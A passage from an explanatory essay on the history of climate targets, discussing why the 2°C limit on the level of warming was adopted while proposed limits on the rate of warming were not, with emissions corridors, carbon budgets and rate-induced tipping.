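To exclude absurd solutions such as a single burst of emissions, the team added the condition that emissions could rise or fall by no more than 2% a year. The method therefore limited both the rate of warming, to protect ecosystems and societies, and the rate of emissions cuts, to protect the economy. With warming limited to 0.2°C per decade, emissions could keep growing for at most about fifteen years and would then have to fall by 2% a year for a long time. If countries began to change course immediately, the transition could take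 up to thirty years. Countries that wanted the smallest possible annual cuts would still have to reduce emissions by at least 0.7% a year.

With a limit of 0.1°C per decade, no emissions path remained. Warming in the model started below that rate, but carbon dioxide would keep building up for years even if emissions fell by 2% a year. Keeping to the AGGG's limit would have required faster cuts. The number of possible paths also depended more on the permitted rate of warming than on the permitted speed of cuts, so Petschel-Held and colleagues thought the discussion should focus on the warming limit.

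Critics had also objected that natural variability alone might exceed such limits. The team replied that a window should either use quantities that vary little or limit the probability of exceeding a threshold. They acknowledged that by this standard their own window, based on temperature and its rate of change, was "of limited use".

### Emissions corridors and the Delft workshops

The Dutch researchers who worked with IMAGE designed their method for climate negotiators. PBL's *The Global Climate System* (1996) presented a "Safe Emissions Corridor" for 1990 to 2010, and Alcamo and Kreileman (1996) described the research behind it in the journal article *Emission scenarios and global climate protection*. An emissions corridor is the range of near-term emissions from which chosen long-term climate limits can still be met. If emissions rise above the top of the corridor, no permitted path can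 keep the world within those limits. The bottom is the lowest level emissions could reach in that period if they fell as fast as the user considered possible.

The researchers built this into a computer program called the safe landing analysis. Because IMAGE was slow to run, they fitted simpler equations to the results of many IMAGE scenarios. Users could set limits on total warming, its rate, sea-level rise and the speed of emission cuts, and see the corridor for a year such as 2010. They could also choose in how many decades warming could exceed the rate limit.

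Negotiators tried out the program at the Delft dialogue workshops, where the researchers met government delegates and non-governmental organisations. Five workshops had taken place by 1998. They accompanied the negotiations that began in Berlin in 1995 and led, at the end of 1997, to the Kyoto Protocol, which set emission limits for industrialised countries. The researchers used the program to examine proposals from the European Union and the Alliance of Small Island States. The negotiators repeatedly suggested adding economic limits to the program.

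### The example of the European goal

Swart and colleagues used the European Union's goal of no more than 2°C above the pre-industrial temperature as their main example. About half a degree of warming had already happened, so they allowed another 1.5°C between 1990 and 2100. They also assumed that global emissions could fall by at most 2% a year.

If the only climate limit was 1.5°C of further warming, the world did not need to cut emissions before 2010. Up to that year, all of the IPCC's emission scenarios, including those with rapid growth, stayed inside the corridor because countries could make up for high emissions by cutting later. The corridor narrowed when the researchers also limited the rate of warming. The table gives the highest permitted emissions in 2010, in billion tonnes of carbon a year, with other greenhouse gases converted to their carbon dioxide equivalent.

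| Limit on the rate of warming | Decades that may exceed it | Highest emissions in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | no cuts needed before 2010 |
| 0.15°C per decade | 3 | 16.7 |
| 0.2°C per decade | 2 | 14.4 |
| 0.15°C per decade | 2 | 12.4 |
| 0.1°C per decade | 2 | 9.6 |

The rate had this effect because total warming and sea-level rise depend mostly on total emissions over the century. A country that emits an extra tonne in 2005 can compensate by emitting a tonne less in 2060, but that later cut cannot slow the warming of the 2010s. Of the climate limits in this example, only the limit on the warming rate required countries to act soon.

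The number of exempt decades mattered at least as much as the limit itself. Raising the limit from 0.15 to 0.2°C per decade allowed 2 billion tonnes more in 2010, while adding a third exempt decade allowed 4.3 billion tonnes more. A limit of 0.15°C with one exempt decade had much the same effect as a limit of 0.1°C with two.

Swart and colleagues included the exemption because the climate and the energy system respond slowly. In IMAGE, the world was already warming by slightly more than 0.15°C per decade, so it would have broken a strict limit at once. But the exemption had no ecological basis, since none of the migration or vegetation studies showed that forests could tolerate two decades of faster warming but not three. The example also didn't limit how fast the world could warm in the exempt decades. If countries used three exempt decades straight after 2000, the limit would first apply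 in 2030, long after the year for which negotiators were setting targets.

The emissions allowed for industrialised countries were just as sensitive to the warming limit. Swart and colleagues calculated them by subtracting the expected emissions of developing countries from the global corridor. With a limit of 0.15°C per decade and two exempt decades, industrialised countries could emit about 5% more in 2010 than in 1990. With a limit of 0.1°C, they had to emit over 40% less. In Kyoto, they agreed to cut emissions by about 5%.

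The forecast of developing countries' emissions also affected how much industrialised countries could emit, though less than the rate of warming did. With a limit of 0.15°C, industrialised countries could emit 22% more than in 1990 if developing countries' emissions grew slowly, but had to emit 7% less if those emissions grew fast.

### Early action, its cost and the risk of delay

These results entered a dispute about when to cut emissions. Some economists argued for delay, because the final concentration of carbon dioxide depends more on total emissions than on when they occur. Waiting would give engineers time to develop cheaper alternatives to fossil fuels, so countries could make large cuts at lower cost. Several participants in the negotiations used the safe landing analysis to argue for early action. Swart and colleagues answered that delay causes faster warming, and that both the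 speed and the total amount of warming harm ecosystems. The case for early cuts was much weaker if negotiators accepted a level target but no rate target.

The case for delay also depended on how fast countries could cut emissions later. In several low-emission scenarios compared by Swart and colleagues, carbon dioxide emissions from energy use fell by 0.5 to 2% a year. Faster cuts were possible only for limited periods, with strong policies and very optimistic assumptions about technology. Lowering the maximum rate of cuts from 2% to 1% a year narrowed the corridor for 2010 from 7.6–12.4 to 8.5–11.4 billion tonnes.

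In response to the negotiators' requests, the researchers made a first estimate of costs. Even with optimistic assumptions about technology, meeting limits compatible with the European goal required spending at least an extra 1% of world output on energy. The strictest limits required 3%, the most the researchers considered realistic. With less optimistic assumptions, even 3% was not enough to meet the European goal. They stressed that the estimate was preliminary, partly because it left out how higher energy spending would affect the rest of the economy. Still, they concluded that the rate of warming was the hardest environmental limit to meet, because energy systems change slowly.

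Each point inside the corridor lies on at least one permitted path, but many paths drawn through the corridor break a limit later. If emissions rose to the top of the corridor by 2010, they would then have to fall at the maximum rate for decades. With the example's limit of 0.15°C per decade, the corridor narrowed considerably if emissions followed the no-policy forecast until 2000, and disappeared if they did so until 2010.

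The IPCC reported a less severe result from a later version of the German method, which allowed warming of 0.2°C per decade and cuts of up to 4% a year. A delay until 2010 still left a corridor, but a much narrower one. If developing countries also started cutting only once their emissions per person matched those of industrialised countries, the IPCC thought the industrialised countries' share looked more like a "straightjacket" than a corridor. So how long the world could wait depended on assumptions about future cuts as well as on the climate limits.

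### Whether a corridor is safe

Bert Bolin, by then the former chairman of the IPCC, asked how anyone could talk about a safe landing "when we don't know where the airport is". The program could calculate how to keep warming below 0.15°C per decade, but not whether that rate was safe. The IPCC's second assessment gave little guidance on which limits to choose.

Swart and colleagues replied that choosing a target is a political decision. By "safe" they meant the risks that decision-makers were willing to accept. Scientists could describe those risks, but people, countries and regions would judge them differently. They also said the program was meant to provide qualitative insights and was less suited to setting detailed targets. They believed the delegates at the Delft workshops had come to understand that "safe" was very subjective.

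This reply is fair to the delegates, who could change the limits themselves and watch the corridor move. But someone who saw only a finished diagram labelled "safe emissions corridor", with a top edge at 12.4 billion tonnes, could easily take it for a scientific finding.

Swart and colleagues also argued that countries could begin with modest changes and adjust the limits as they learned more. This would work only if emissions stayed well below the top of the corridor. At the top, countries would already have to make the fastest possible cuts after 2010, so they could not cut faster if the tolerable rate turned out to be lower than they had assumed.

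## Why 2°C became the target and the rate did not

In 1990 the AGGG proposed limits on both the level and the rate of warming, and Germany's advisory council, the WBGU, did the same in 1995. In 1996 the European Union's environment ministers adopted a 2°C limit on the level but no limit on the rate, and other governments followed them over the next two decades.

### Adoption from 1996 to 2015

The ministers met on 25 and 26 June 1996. According to DeSmog (2022), they agreed that global average temperatures "should not exceed 2 degrees above pre-industrial level", and that carbon dioxide concentrations below 550 ppm should guide efforts to limit emissions. Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister, was among those who signed.

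Geden, in *Modifying the 2°C Target* (2013), considers the European Union's campaign for the target the crucial factor in its later success. European heads of government approved the target in 2005, and from 2007 they gradually won over their main negotiating partners, including China, India and the United States. American support came slowly, and at the 2008 G8 summit US diplomats reportedly removed references to 2°C from a draft proposed by the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, according to Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* (2014).

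At the Copenhagen conference in December 2009, leaders failed to agree on a binding treaty, but in the Copenhagen Accord they recognised "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C. The parties to the climate convention formally adopted the limit a year later in Cancún. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, they agreed to hold warming "well below 2°C" and to try to limit it to 1.5°C.

The convention's clause about time is still in force, but it became less prominent in later agreements. In Copenhagen, leaders repeated the aim of preventing dangerous interference with the climate but left out the sentence about letting ecosystems adapt naturally. The Paris Agreement includes the goal of increasing the "ability to adapt" without threatening food production, a goal that mainly concerns human adaptation.

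A limit on the rate did survive in less prominent places. For some years the European Environment Agency, which compiles environmental data for the European Union, compared the temperature record with an indicative limit of 0.2°C per decade as well as with the 2°C target. The comparison showed governments whether the world was warming too fast by that standard, but it did not commit them to any action.

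The ministers gave no reason in their 1996 statement for leaving out a limit on the rate of warming, so most explanations are inferences. A cause can explain that decision only if it existed by 1996 and counted against a rate limit more than against a limit on the level of warming. Later developments can explain only why governments did not add a rate limit afterwards.

### The case for each number

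In *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (1997), Agrawala makes two objections to the maximum of 0.1°C per decade that participants in the Bellagio workshop proposed. First, although ecological thresholds might exist in particular settings, the scientific basis for a single threshold covering all of nature and society was still questionable ten years after the workshop. Second, deciding which changes a society should tolerate is a value judgement, which scientists were not qualified to make.

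Both objections apply equally to 2°C. In *History of the 2°C climate target* (2010), Randalls traces the figure to rules of thumb that scientists and economists developed from the 1970s. One of them, the economist William Nordhaus, wrote that warming of 2 or 3°C would take the climate outside the range of the last several hundred thousand years, which Carbon Brief describes as a tangential point in his papers. The WBGU used a similar argument in 1995 but reached 2°C only by adding half a degree to the range of past temperatures. Pielke argues in *The Two Degree Temperature Target is Arbitrary and Untethered* that the WBGU's method would now give 1°C, a level the world has already passed.

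The AGGG's own report warned that warming beyond 1°C might cause "rapid, unpredictable, and non-linear responses" and extensive damage to ecosystems. In *Europe's long-term climate target* (2007), Tol found the arguments for Europe's 2°C target "rather thin" and complained of "sloppy reasoning" and selective citation. Knutti and colleagues concluded that no scientific assessment ever defended or recommended a particular target.

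The ministers' limits of 2°C and 550 ppm were also poorly matched. In the IPCC's assessment, doubling carbon dioxide from its pre-industrial concentration of about 280 ppm would eventually warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5°C. Since 550 ppm is almost a doubling, it would keep warming to 2°C only if the warming from a doubling lay near the bottom of that range. A later calculation from the published values of the climate model that the WBGU used gives about 3.3°C of eventual warming at 550 ppm. The European Commission (2007) adopted a stricter concentration limit for 2°C, holding that concentrations had to stay "well below" 550 ppm with all greenhouse gases included, which would require global emission cuts of 15 to 50% by 2050.

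The rate's weak derivation therefore cannot explain why the ministers left it out, since the level they accepted had much the same weakness. But the AGGG's higher level and the WBGU's ceiling were both 2°C, whereas their rates were 0.1 and 0.2°C per decade. The agreement on 2°C may have made the level look more firmly established, although it was partly a coincidence of rounding and generous margins.

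### How the IPCC displaced the Advisory Group

The AGGG was in a poor position to promote any of its targets. Agrawala lists six members, two nominated by each of the three sponsoring organisations. They had no budget, no specific mandate and no formal duty to report, even to the sponsors' governing bodies. Bert Bolin, one of the six, recalled that the group had "no money and no muscle". The Rockefeller Brothers Fund, an American foundation, paid for the 1987 workshops where participants proposed the rate. Many of the AGGG's overcommitted members had little influence over those workshops.

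The World Meteorological Organization's executive council called for an intergovernmental assessment in June 1987, several months before the workshops in Villach and Bellagio. That timing does not fit the idea that governments created the IPCC to get rid of such proposals.

The call came largely from the United States, where government agencies disagreed about whether to negotiate a climate treaty. The Department of Energy rejected the 1985 Villach meeting's findings as a basis for a treaty because government officials had not prepared them. The White House thought the evidence too uncertain to justify expensive policies, while the Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department were open to a treaty. An assessment run by governments suited all of them because it involved officials and delayed action, but also made an eventual treaty more feasible.

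Pearce and Mahony (2023) also describe the AGGG as small, underfunded and arguably too far from the policy process to be effective. According to the International Science Council, policymakers wanted a new body controlled by representatives whom each country appointed. *Origin and Design*, a history of the IPCC's founding, points out that this arrangement gave governments a direct way to influence the panel's work. Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations for the climate convention, thought the arrangement also taught many officials about the problem and made them more willing to negotiate. The AGGG had no comparable audience of officials for its targets.

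All Our Yesterdays' *July 2, 1988* (2026), a blog post on climate history, quotes a later article in which Agrawala credits the AGGG with creative ideas, including "tolerable rates" of warming. But the group declined quickly. Many of its members, who already played marginal roles, dropped out after a conference in Toronto in June 1988. The Stockholm Environment Institute published the group's reports in 1990, but the IPCC's first assessment overshadowed them. The AGGG met for the last time that year.

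Franz notes in *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change* (1997) that the scientists around the Villach meetings kept pushing for targets and timetables. The IPCC did not take over that role. Its mandate does not allow it to prescribe policy, and Geden reports that none of its assessments had made an explicit case for 2°C.

The AGGG's displacement does not explain why the European Union championed the group's 2°C limit and not its rate limit. Historians have documented the displacement well, and it happened early enough to matter in 1996. But both limits lost the same sponsor, and the IPCC recommended neither. The displacement meant that any target now needed a government to champion it.

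### A limit the world had already exceeded

The world warmed by about 0.13°C per decade in the 1970s and 1980s, so it was already exceeding the AGGG's rate limit when the group published it. To comply, governments would have had to slow the warming itself, not just the growth of emissions. The world was much further from the 2°C limit. By the WBGU's figures, it had warmed by 0.7°C by 1995 and could warm by another 1.3°C. That would have taken a century at 0.13°C per decade, and more than forty years even at the IPCC's business-as-usual rate of 0.3°C.

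Knutti and colleagues describe 2°C as a consensus on what policymakers at the time considered both tolerable and realistically achievable. Those policymakers would have immediately judged a limit of 0.1°C per decade unachievable. This is one of the strongest explanations for why the AGGG's rate limit was not adopted, because it fits the timing and gives a stronger reason to reject a limit on the rate of warming than one on the level.

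This explanation works less well for the WBGU's limit of 0.2°C per decade, which the world was not yet exceeding in 1996. The ministers could have adopted both of the council's limits. They are unlikely to have feared the resulting cuts, since in 1997 the European Union proposed that industrialised countries reduce emissions by 15% by 2010, far more than the 5% those countries accepted in Kyoto.

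Governments have also adopted targets that looked out of reach. Geden called the 2°C target "patently unrealistic" in 2013, and Knutti and colleagues thought in 2015 that the world was unlikely to meet a 1.5°C limit without first exceeding it. Weeks later, governments wrote both numbers into the Paris Agreement. They may have preferred a level to a rate because failure would take longer to show. A government can support a level that is missed decades later, under other leaders, whereas measured warming can show within a decade or two that a rate target has been missed. This explanation is inferred from political incentives, and the ministers are not known to have given it.

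### Studies of a warmer world

Until the late 1990s, most researchers compared today's climate with a stable future one, often one with twice as much carbon dioxide, as Emanuel and colleagues did in 1985. This comparison gives the same result whether the warming takes 50 years or 500.

Piers Forster, a climate physicist at the University of Leeds, told DeSmog that after the convention, scientists worked hard to define dangerous climate change, usually based on specific ecological limits. Because their main evidence came from comparing settled states, they could express those limits much more easily as temperatures than as rates. In 1996, ministers could look up the likely effects of a given level of warming, but there was hardly anything comparable for a given rate. The IMAGE simulations that linked several rates of warming to the vegetation left behind came out in 1998.

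The timing fits, but nobody had derived 2°C from those studies, so they provided familiar terms for discussing it more than a reason to choose it. Later research strengthened the position of the 2°C target. Knutti and colleagues report that very hot days become about six times as frequent worldwide with 1°C of warming and more than twenty times with 2°C.

Governments also influenced which limits experts assessed. In Cancún, they asked for a review of whether to lower the target from 2 to 1.5°C. The experts in the review concluded that governments should not regard warming of up to 2°C as safe, and that less would be preferable. No government asked for a similar comparison of warming rates of 0.1 and 0.2°C per decade.

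### Measuring a decade's trend

Global temperature varies naturally from year to year, which matters far more for a rate than for a level. Suppose that yearly temperatures scatter around a straight warming trend with a standard deviation of s. If each year's departure from the line is independent, the standard error of the trend over n years, meaning its typical error, is

error per year = s × √(12 / (n³ − n))

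A realistic value of s is about 0.1°C. The typical error is then 0.11°C per decade for a ten-year trend, 0.04°C for a twenty-year trend and 0.02°C for a thirty-year trend. Over ten years, the error is as large as the AGGG's limit itself. By contrast, a ten-year average of the temperature has an error of only about 0.03°C, less than 2% of a 2°C limit. (This is an illustration. Warm and cold years tend to cluster, so the real errors are larger.)

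Measuring the rate of warming over a longer period gives a steadier result but is slower to show changes. A thirty-year trend describes the rate around the middle of the period, about fifteen years ago. If warming sped up, governments might learn of it only after a decade or more.

If governments had adopted the AGGG's limit and measured warming from 1998 to 2012, they could have declared success while emissions were rising fast. In its 2013 assessment, the IPCC estimated that warming over those years was 0.05°C per decade, with an uncertainty range from −0.05 to 0.15°C. The period began with a strong El Niño, which made the first year unusually warm and the trend flatter. The IPCC's longer trend, for 1951 to 2012, was 0.12°C per decade, slightly above the limit.

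Researchers later revised the low figure upwards. In *Coverage bias in the HadCRUT4 temperature series and its impact on recent temperature trends* (2014), Kevin Cowtan and Robert Way filled gaps in a widely used record, especially in the fast-warming Arctic, which raised its trend for 1997 to 2012 from 0.05 to 0.12°C per decade. In *Possible artifacts of data biases in the recent global surface warming hiatus* (2015), Thomas Karl and colleagues made corrections that included adjusting for differences between ship and buoy measurements of sea temperature. Their trend for 1998 to 2012 was 0.09°C per decade. Whether the world had met a limit of 0.1°C per decade would have depended on the choice of dataset and starting year.

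The table brings together rates for different periods.

| Period | Observed warming per decade | Human-induced warming per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Century to 1990 (IPCC) | 0.03–0.06°C | – |
| 1970s and 1980s (Swart and colleagues) | 0.13°C | – |
| 1951–2012 (IPCC) | 0.12°C | – |
| 1998–2012 (IPCC) | 0.05°C | – |
| 1998–2012 (Karl and colleagues) | 0.09°C | – |
| 2010–2019 (Forster and colleagues) | 0.37°C | 0.26°C |
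| 2016–2025 (Forster and colleagues) | 0.30°C | 0.27°C |

The present human-induced rate of 0.27°C per decade is far enough above 0.1°C that the difference is clear despite the noise in temperature records. But climate scientists still disagree about whether warming has recently accelerated. Claudie Beaulieu and colleagues, in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet* (2024), found no clear change in the temperature trend since the 1970s. James Hansen and colleagues, in *Global Warming Has Accelerated* (2025), argued that warming had sped up, partly because cleaner ship fuel had reduced the pollution that reflects sunlight.

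In *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, first circulated in 2025, Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf removed the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun before testing the trend. They found that the world had warmed faster since about 2015 than in any earlier ten-year period since 1945. Much of the disagreement about acceleration comes from removing these natural swings, which makes a change easier to detect but makes the result depend on how well the researchers estimated them. With a rate target of 0.1°C per decade, both sides would agree that the world had missed the target but disagree about whether it was getting further away, which governments would need to know to judge their policies.

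Noise in the temperature record could have counted against a rate target in 1996. The IPCC had concluded only the year before that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". Scientists who could barely detect that influence could not have measured how fast it was warming the climate with much confidence. There is no direct evidence that this affected the ministers, however. The slow warming after 1998 came too late to affect their decision, but it may have discouraged anyone from reviving a rate target before the Paris Agreement.

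### A number that governments could agree on

Supporters of 2°C have often praised its simplicity. Thomas Stocker, who co-chaired the IPCC's working group on climate science, told Carbon Brief that it was "pragmatic, simple and straightforward to understand and communicate". Richard Betts of the Met Office, the UK's weather service, compared it to a speed limit. How dangerous a speed is depends on the road, the car and the driver, but separate limits for every case would be unworkable, so the authorities use their judgement to set a general one.

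Carbon Brief's full title calls 2°C "climate change's speed limit". The comparison fits the way governments chose the number, but it is misleading because the target limits how far the world may warm, not how fast. A reader could easily assume that the target already covers speed and so see no need for a separate rate limit.

A limit of 0.1°C per decade is a single number, just as 2°C is, but it needs more explanation. Negotiators would have had to decide what period to measure it over, how to treat natural swings in temperature and whether to exempt any decades. The Dutch researchers' emissions corridors showed how much those choices mattered. The University of Leeds' *1.5°C* describes temperature as the simplest way to predict the global consequences of warming.

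The 2°C target has similar gaps, which negotiators left open. In *The feasibility of two degrees* (2010), Tol asks whether the target includes natural variability, whether the world may exceed it temporarily, and whether governments must meet it with certainty or only with a 50% probability. The vagueness may have helped, because countries that disagreed about these questions could all support 2°C, and since the world was still well below it, they did not have to answer them yet. Under a rate target, the answers would have immediately determined whether the world was complying.

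Knutti and colleagues call 2°C a "focal point", a number around which parties can coordinate because each expects the others to choose it too. Once the European Union had adopted it, other governments could save effort by arguing about the same number. This effect grew after 1996, so it better explains how the target spread than why it was first chosen. The Copenhagen Accord's reference to "the scientific view" added to the number's authority, although according to the University of Leeds there had been no full scientific assessment of a safe level by then.

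Focal points can lose out, as the rate of warming did. Randalls identifies Vellinga and Swart's traffic light, which was based partly on warming per decade, as one of the roots of the 2°C target. The target kept the idea of managing climate risk by temperature but not the traffic light's rates. After 1996, any government that wanted to restore those rates would have had to reopen a compromise that took until 2010 to be accepted worldwide.

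Two explanations for the 1996 choice fit the evidence best. A temperature target was simpler in this practical sense, and a rate limit would have required countries to act immediately. These explanations reinforce each other, because the details of a rate target are hardest to negotiate when they determine whether countries are already in breach.

### Carbon budgets

In 2009, several groups of researchers showed that peak warming depends mainly on the total amount of carbon dioxide that people ever emit. The relationship is close to a straight line:

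warming = k × total emissions

In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC estimated that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon emitted warms the planet by about 1.65°C. A limit of 2°C therefore corresponds to a carbon budget of roughly 1,200 billion tonnes since the start of industrialisation, if we ignore other greenhouse gases. Knutti and colleagues explain that every tonne counts against the budget, wherever and whenever it is emitted. They estimated that the budget remaining for a better than 66% chance of staying below 2°C would last about thirty years if emissions stayed at 2015 levels.

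This gave the level a strong practical advantage. Governments could divide a fixed total among countries and companies, and could see that emissions eventually had to fall almost to zero. In 2009 the WBGU, which had once proposed a limit on the rate as well, used the 2°C limit to propose a global budget of 750 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for 2010 to 2050.

A carbon budget limits how much the world warms, but not how fast. Emitting 12 billion tonnes of carbon a year for a century would use the same 1,200-billion-tonne budget as emitting 24 billion tonnes a year for fifty years. Both would cause about 2°C of warming, but the first would do so at 0.2°C per decade and the second at 0.4°C.

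The research came 13 years after the European ministers' decision, too late to explain their choice or most of the European campaign that led to the Copenhagen Accord. But it helps explain why governments kept the level afterwards and why few people suggested adding a rate.

The same equation could have supported a rate target, though, because it also links the rate of warming to annual emissions:

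warming per year = k × emissions per year

To keep warming to 0.1°C per decade, the world could emit at most about 6 billion tonnes of carbon a year. It emitted 7.6 billion tonnes a year in the mid-1990s, so a cut of about 20% would have been enough. This calculation is a later reconstruction that covers only carbon dioxide and ignores the short delay between emissions and warming. Knutti and colleagues note that emission cuts slow warming within years, which makes such a limit physically plausible.

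Such a ceiling would have been as easy to state as a carbon budget, but countries could have emitted 6 billion tonnes every year and met it indefinitely while the world kept warming by 1°C per century. Only the level target required them to bring emissions close to zero, which was necessary to stop the warming.

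## Damage that depends on the speed of warming

Governments adopted only a target for the level of warming, so its speed depends on when countries cut their emissions. The vegetation simulations suggest that faster warming would do more damage even if the final temperature were the same, because forests need time to follow a change in climate. Climate scientists have also studied whether fast warming could make soils and ocean currents fail abruptly when slower warming would not.

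### Three routes to the same concentration

*Climate change impacts are sensitive to the concentration stabilization path* (O'Neill and Oppenheimer, 2004) compares different routes to the same final concentration of greenhouse gases. The final levels are 500, 600 and 700 ppm, with the effects of all gases and airborne particles expressed as an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide.

On the slow routes, countries start to limit emissions around 2005 and the concentration rises gradually until 2200. On the rapid routes, they wait until about 2030 and the concentration reaches its final level by 2100. The rapid routes to 500 ppm start in 2010 instead, because 2030 would be too late for a smooth path. On the overshoot routes, the concentration climbs to 100 ppm above its final level by 2100 and takes another century to come back down.

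| Route to 600 ppm | Highest warming after 2000 | Fastest warming per decade | Time above 0.2°C per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1.7°C | 0.16°C | none |
| Rapid | 1.7°C | 0.29°C | about 35 years |
| Overshoot | 2.0°C | 0.32°C | about 50 years |

The rates in the table are medians across a range of emissions forecasts and assume that doubling carbon dioxide eventually warms the world by 2.5°C. If doubling it causes 4.5°C of warming, the rate on the rapid route reaches 0.4°C per decade and stays above 0.2°C per decade for at least 60 years. Projected temperatures in 2100 differ by 0.5 to 1.2°C between routes to the same final concentration, at least as much as the eventual difference between one final concentration and the next. After about 2250, the route no longer affects the projected temperature.

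O'Neill and Oppenheimer then considered how these differences could affect vulnerable systems. Coral reefs might enter an era of sustained bleaching after another 1°C of warming, and the overshoot route to 500 ppm is about half a degree warmer than the other two for a long period. Greenland could warm by up to 4.7°C on that route, compared with 3.7°C on the others. In one ice-sheet model, local warming of more than 3°C eventually melts all of Greenland's ice. Overshoot could also put ten times as many people at risk of water shortages in the 2080s.

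The damage in these examples depends on how warm the world temporarily becomes, so they are arguments against overshoot more than against fast warming. A limit on peak temperature would already rule out much of this damage, but the climate convention's aim of a stable final greenhouse gas concentration would not.

The slow and rapid routes peak at the same temperature, so comparing them isolates the effect of speed much better. But the evidence for extra damage on the rapid routes was thin. O'Neill and Oppenheimer relied mainly on the AGGG's 1990 limit of 0.1°C per decade and noted that researchers had published surprisingly few comparisons since. Their study shows that delay exposes ecosystems to faster warming for decades longer, but it adds no new evidence about which rate is harmful. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) cited it for the general point that the shape of an emissions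 path affects climate impacts.

### Rate-induced tipping

In rate-induced tipping, a system that could cope with a range of conditions if it reached them slowly fails because conditions change too fast for it to follow. Ritchie and Sieber (2015), in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, compare the system to a particle resting at the bottom of a well that moves sideways. The particle lags a little but stays inside if the well moves slowly, whereas a fast-moving well leaves it climbing the side until it escapes, even though the well keeps its shape and always has a resting place at the bottom. In the more familiar kind of tipping, the well becomes shallower as conditions change, until it can no longer hold the particle.

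They study the simplest equation with this behaviour, which is easier to follow when rewritten in terms of the lag. Let L be the system's distance from its resting place, and let r be the speed at which the resting place moves. In the model's units, the edge of the well is at a distance of 2, and

change in L per unit of time = r − L × (2 − L)

The second term is the pull back towards the resting place. It grows with the lag at first, reaches its maximum of 1 when L = 1, and then weakens. If r is less than 1, the lag settles where the two terms balance. If r stays above 1, the pull is never strong enough and the system eventually crosses the edge. The critical rate is therefore r = 1, and it is like the one for species.

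This critical rate applies to a steady change that never ends. Ritchie and Sieber examined a change that speeds up, slows down and stops after the resting place has moved by 3 units. In that case, the system survives as long as the speed at the fastest moment is below 3, three times the steady limit. If the resting place moves by less than 2 units in total, no speed is high enough to cause tipping, because even an instant jump would leave the system inside the well. (The threefold difference and the safe distance are later calculations from the published equations.)

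For a system like this, a brief period of fast warming may be harmless, which gives some physical support for exempting a few decades from a rate limit. A strict enough level target could also make a rate limit unnecessary. Both conclusions depend on how much margin a real system has, and nobody knows that for most parts of the climate.

Governments might not get much warning. Before an ordinary tipping point, a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations become larger and last longer. In Ritchie and Sieber's model with random disturbances, these signs were only starting to appear when conditions were changing fastest. Tipping was most likely somewhat later, when the change was already slowing down. A government could therefore slow the warming, think the danger had passed and still see the system fail.

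### Runaway heating in peat

The standard example in climate science is peat soil, which is made of partly decayed plant matter that has built up over centuries, usually in wet ground. Microbes in peat release heat when they break down the carbon, as they do in a compost heap. Luke and Cox, and then Wieczorek and colleagues in 2011, studied how this heat could run out of control, an effect they called the compost-bomb instability. Ritchie and Sieber explain that the modelled soil has a stable state at every fixed air temperature, but releases a sharp burst of carbon if the air warms faster than a critical rate.

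The runaway begins when warmer air heats the soil and microbes break down its carbon faster. This releases more heat, which warms the soil further. If the air warms slowly, the extra decomposition uses up enough carbon that the microbes' heat output falls again. If the air warms quickly, the microbes speed up while most of the carbon is still there. The soil then gains heat faster than it can lose it, and the carbon it releases adds to global warming.

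A simplified reconstruction shows what determines the critical rate. Suppose the microbes keep the peat h degrees warmer than the air, and a temperature rise of s degrees makes decomposition about 2.7 times as fast. If the peat warms by another 1°C, the microbes produce enough extra heat to warm it by a further h/s degrees. While h is smaller than s, each round of extra warming is smaller than the one before and the temperature stabilizes, but once h is larger than s, each round is bigger and the temperature keeps climbing.

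When new plant matter replaces carbon as fast as it decays, h has a steady value H, which is the same in cold and warm climates because a warmer soil holds less carbon. Fast warming pushes h above H. The shrinking carbon stock then pulls it back by k × (h − H) degrees a year, where k is the share of the carbon that decays each year. At the edge of the runaway h equals s, so the air can warm by roughly

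critical rate = k × (s − H)

With illustrative values of 11°C for s, 8°C for H and 3% a year for k, the critical rate is 0.09°C a year, or 0.9°C per decade. That is more than three times the present human-induced rate of 0.27°C per decade. But the fastest-warming places warm at about 2.5 times the global average, which would be almost 0.7°C per decade. If H were 10°C, the critical rate would be 0.3°C per decade, and peat in those places would already be warming too fast.

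These limits may be too low. With the first set of values, a sudden jump of half a degree would also start a runaway, and regional temperatures often differ by more than that from one year to the next. If real peat were so fragile, many peatlands should already have overheated. The simplified model leaves out water, which absorbs heat and keeps oxygen away from the microbes. Compost heaps sometimes heat up until they catch fire, but the idea that climate warming could do this to whole peatlands comes from models, not observation.

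### The Atlantic overturning circulation

In the Atlantic, warm surface water flows north, cools, sinks and returns south at depth. This overturning circulation carries a lot of heat towards Europe. Warming and meltwater make the surface water lighter, so less of it sinks.

In 1997, Stocker and Schmittner tested different speeds of warming in a simplified ocean model. In O'Neill and Oppenheimer's rough summary of the result, the circulation collapses if the world warms by more than 0.3°C per decade for a century. The amount of warming the circulation could withstand depended on how fast the warming happened. This may be because slow warming gives the deeper water time to warm too, which preserves more of the density difference that makes surface water sink.

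In this model, the collapse occurs only if warming of 0.3°C per decade lasts for a century and reaches 3°C. The present rate is only slightly lower, but human-induced warming so far is 1.37°C, and at 0.3°C per decade it would take about two decades to reach 2°C. Governments that kept to the 2°C target would therefore also avoid the modelled collapse.

Lohmann and Ditlevsen used a more detailed ocean model in 2021 and increased the flow of meltwater instead of the temperature. The circulation could collapse after a fast increase in meltwater, even when a slow increase to the same flow would not have stopped it. Small differences in the starting state could determine whether it collapsed, so the model had no sharp critical rate. This makes a precise safe limit harder to set, but it strengthens the case for staying well away from fast change.

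These are also model results. Scientists have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004, which is too short a record to reveal the rate at which it would collapse. *Limiting Overshoot*, a 2026 report by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), included the circulation among its concerns. According to The Free Press Journal's *World Set To Breach 1.5°C Warming Limit, But Route Back Remains Open*, UNEP linked the risk of crossing tipping points to how high temperatures rise and how long they stay there. As reported, it gave no separate limit for the speed of warming.

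### The proposal to add a rate to the carbon budget

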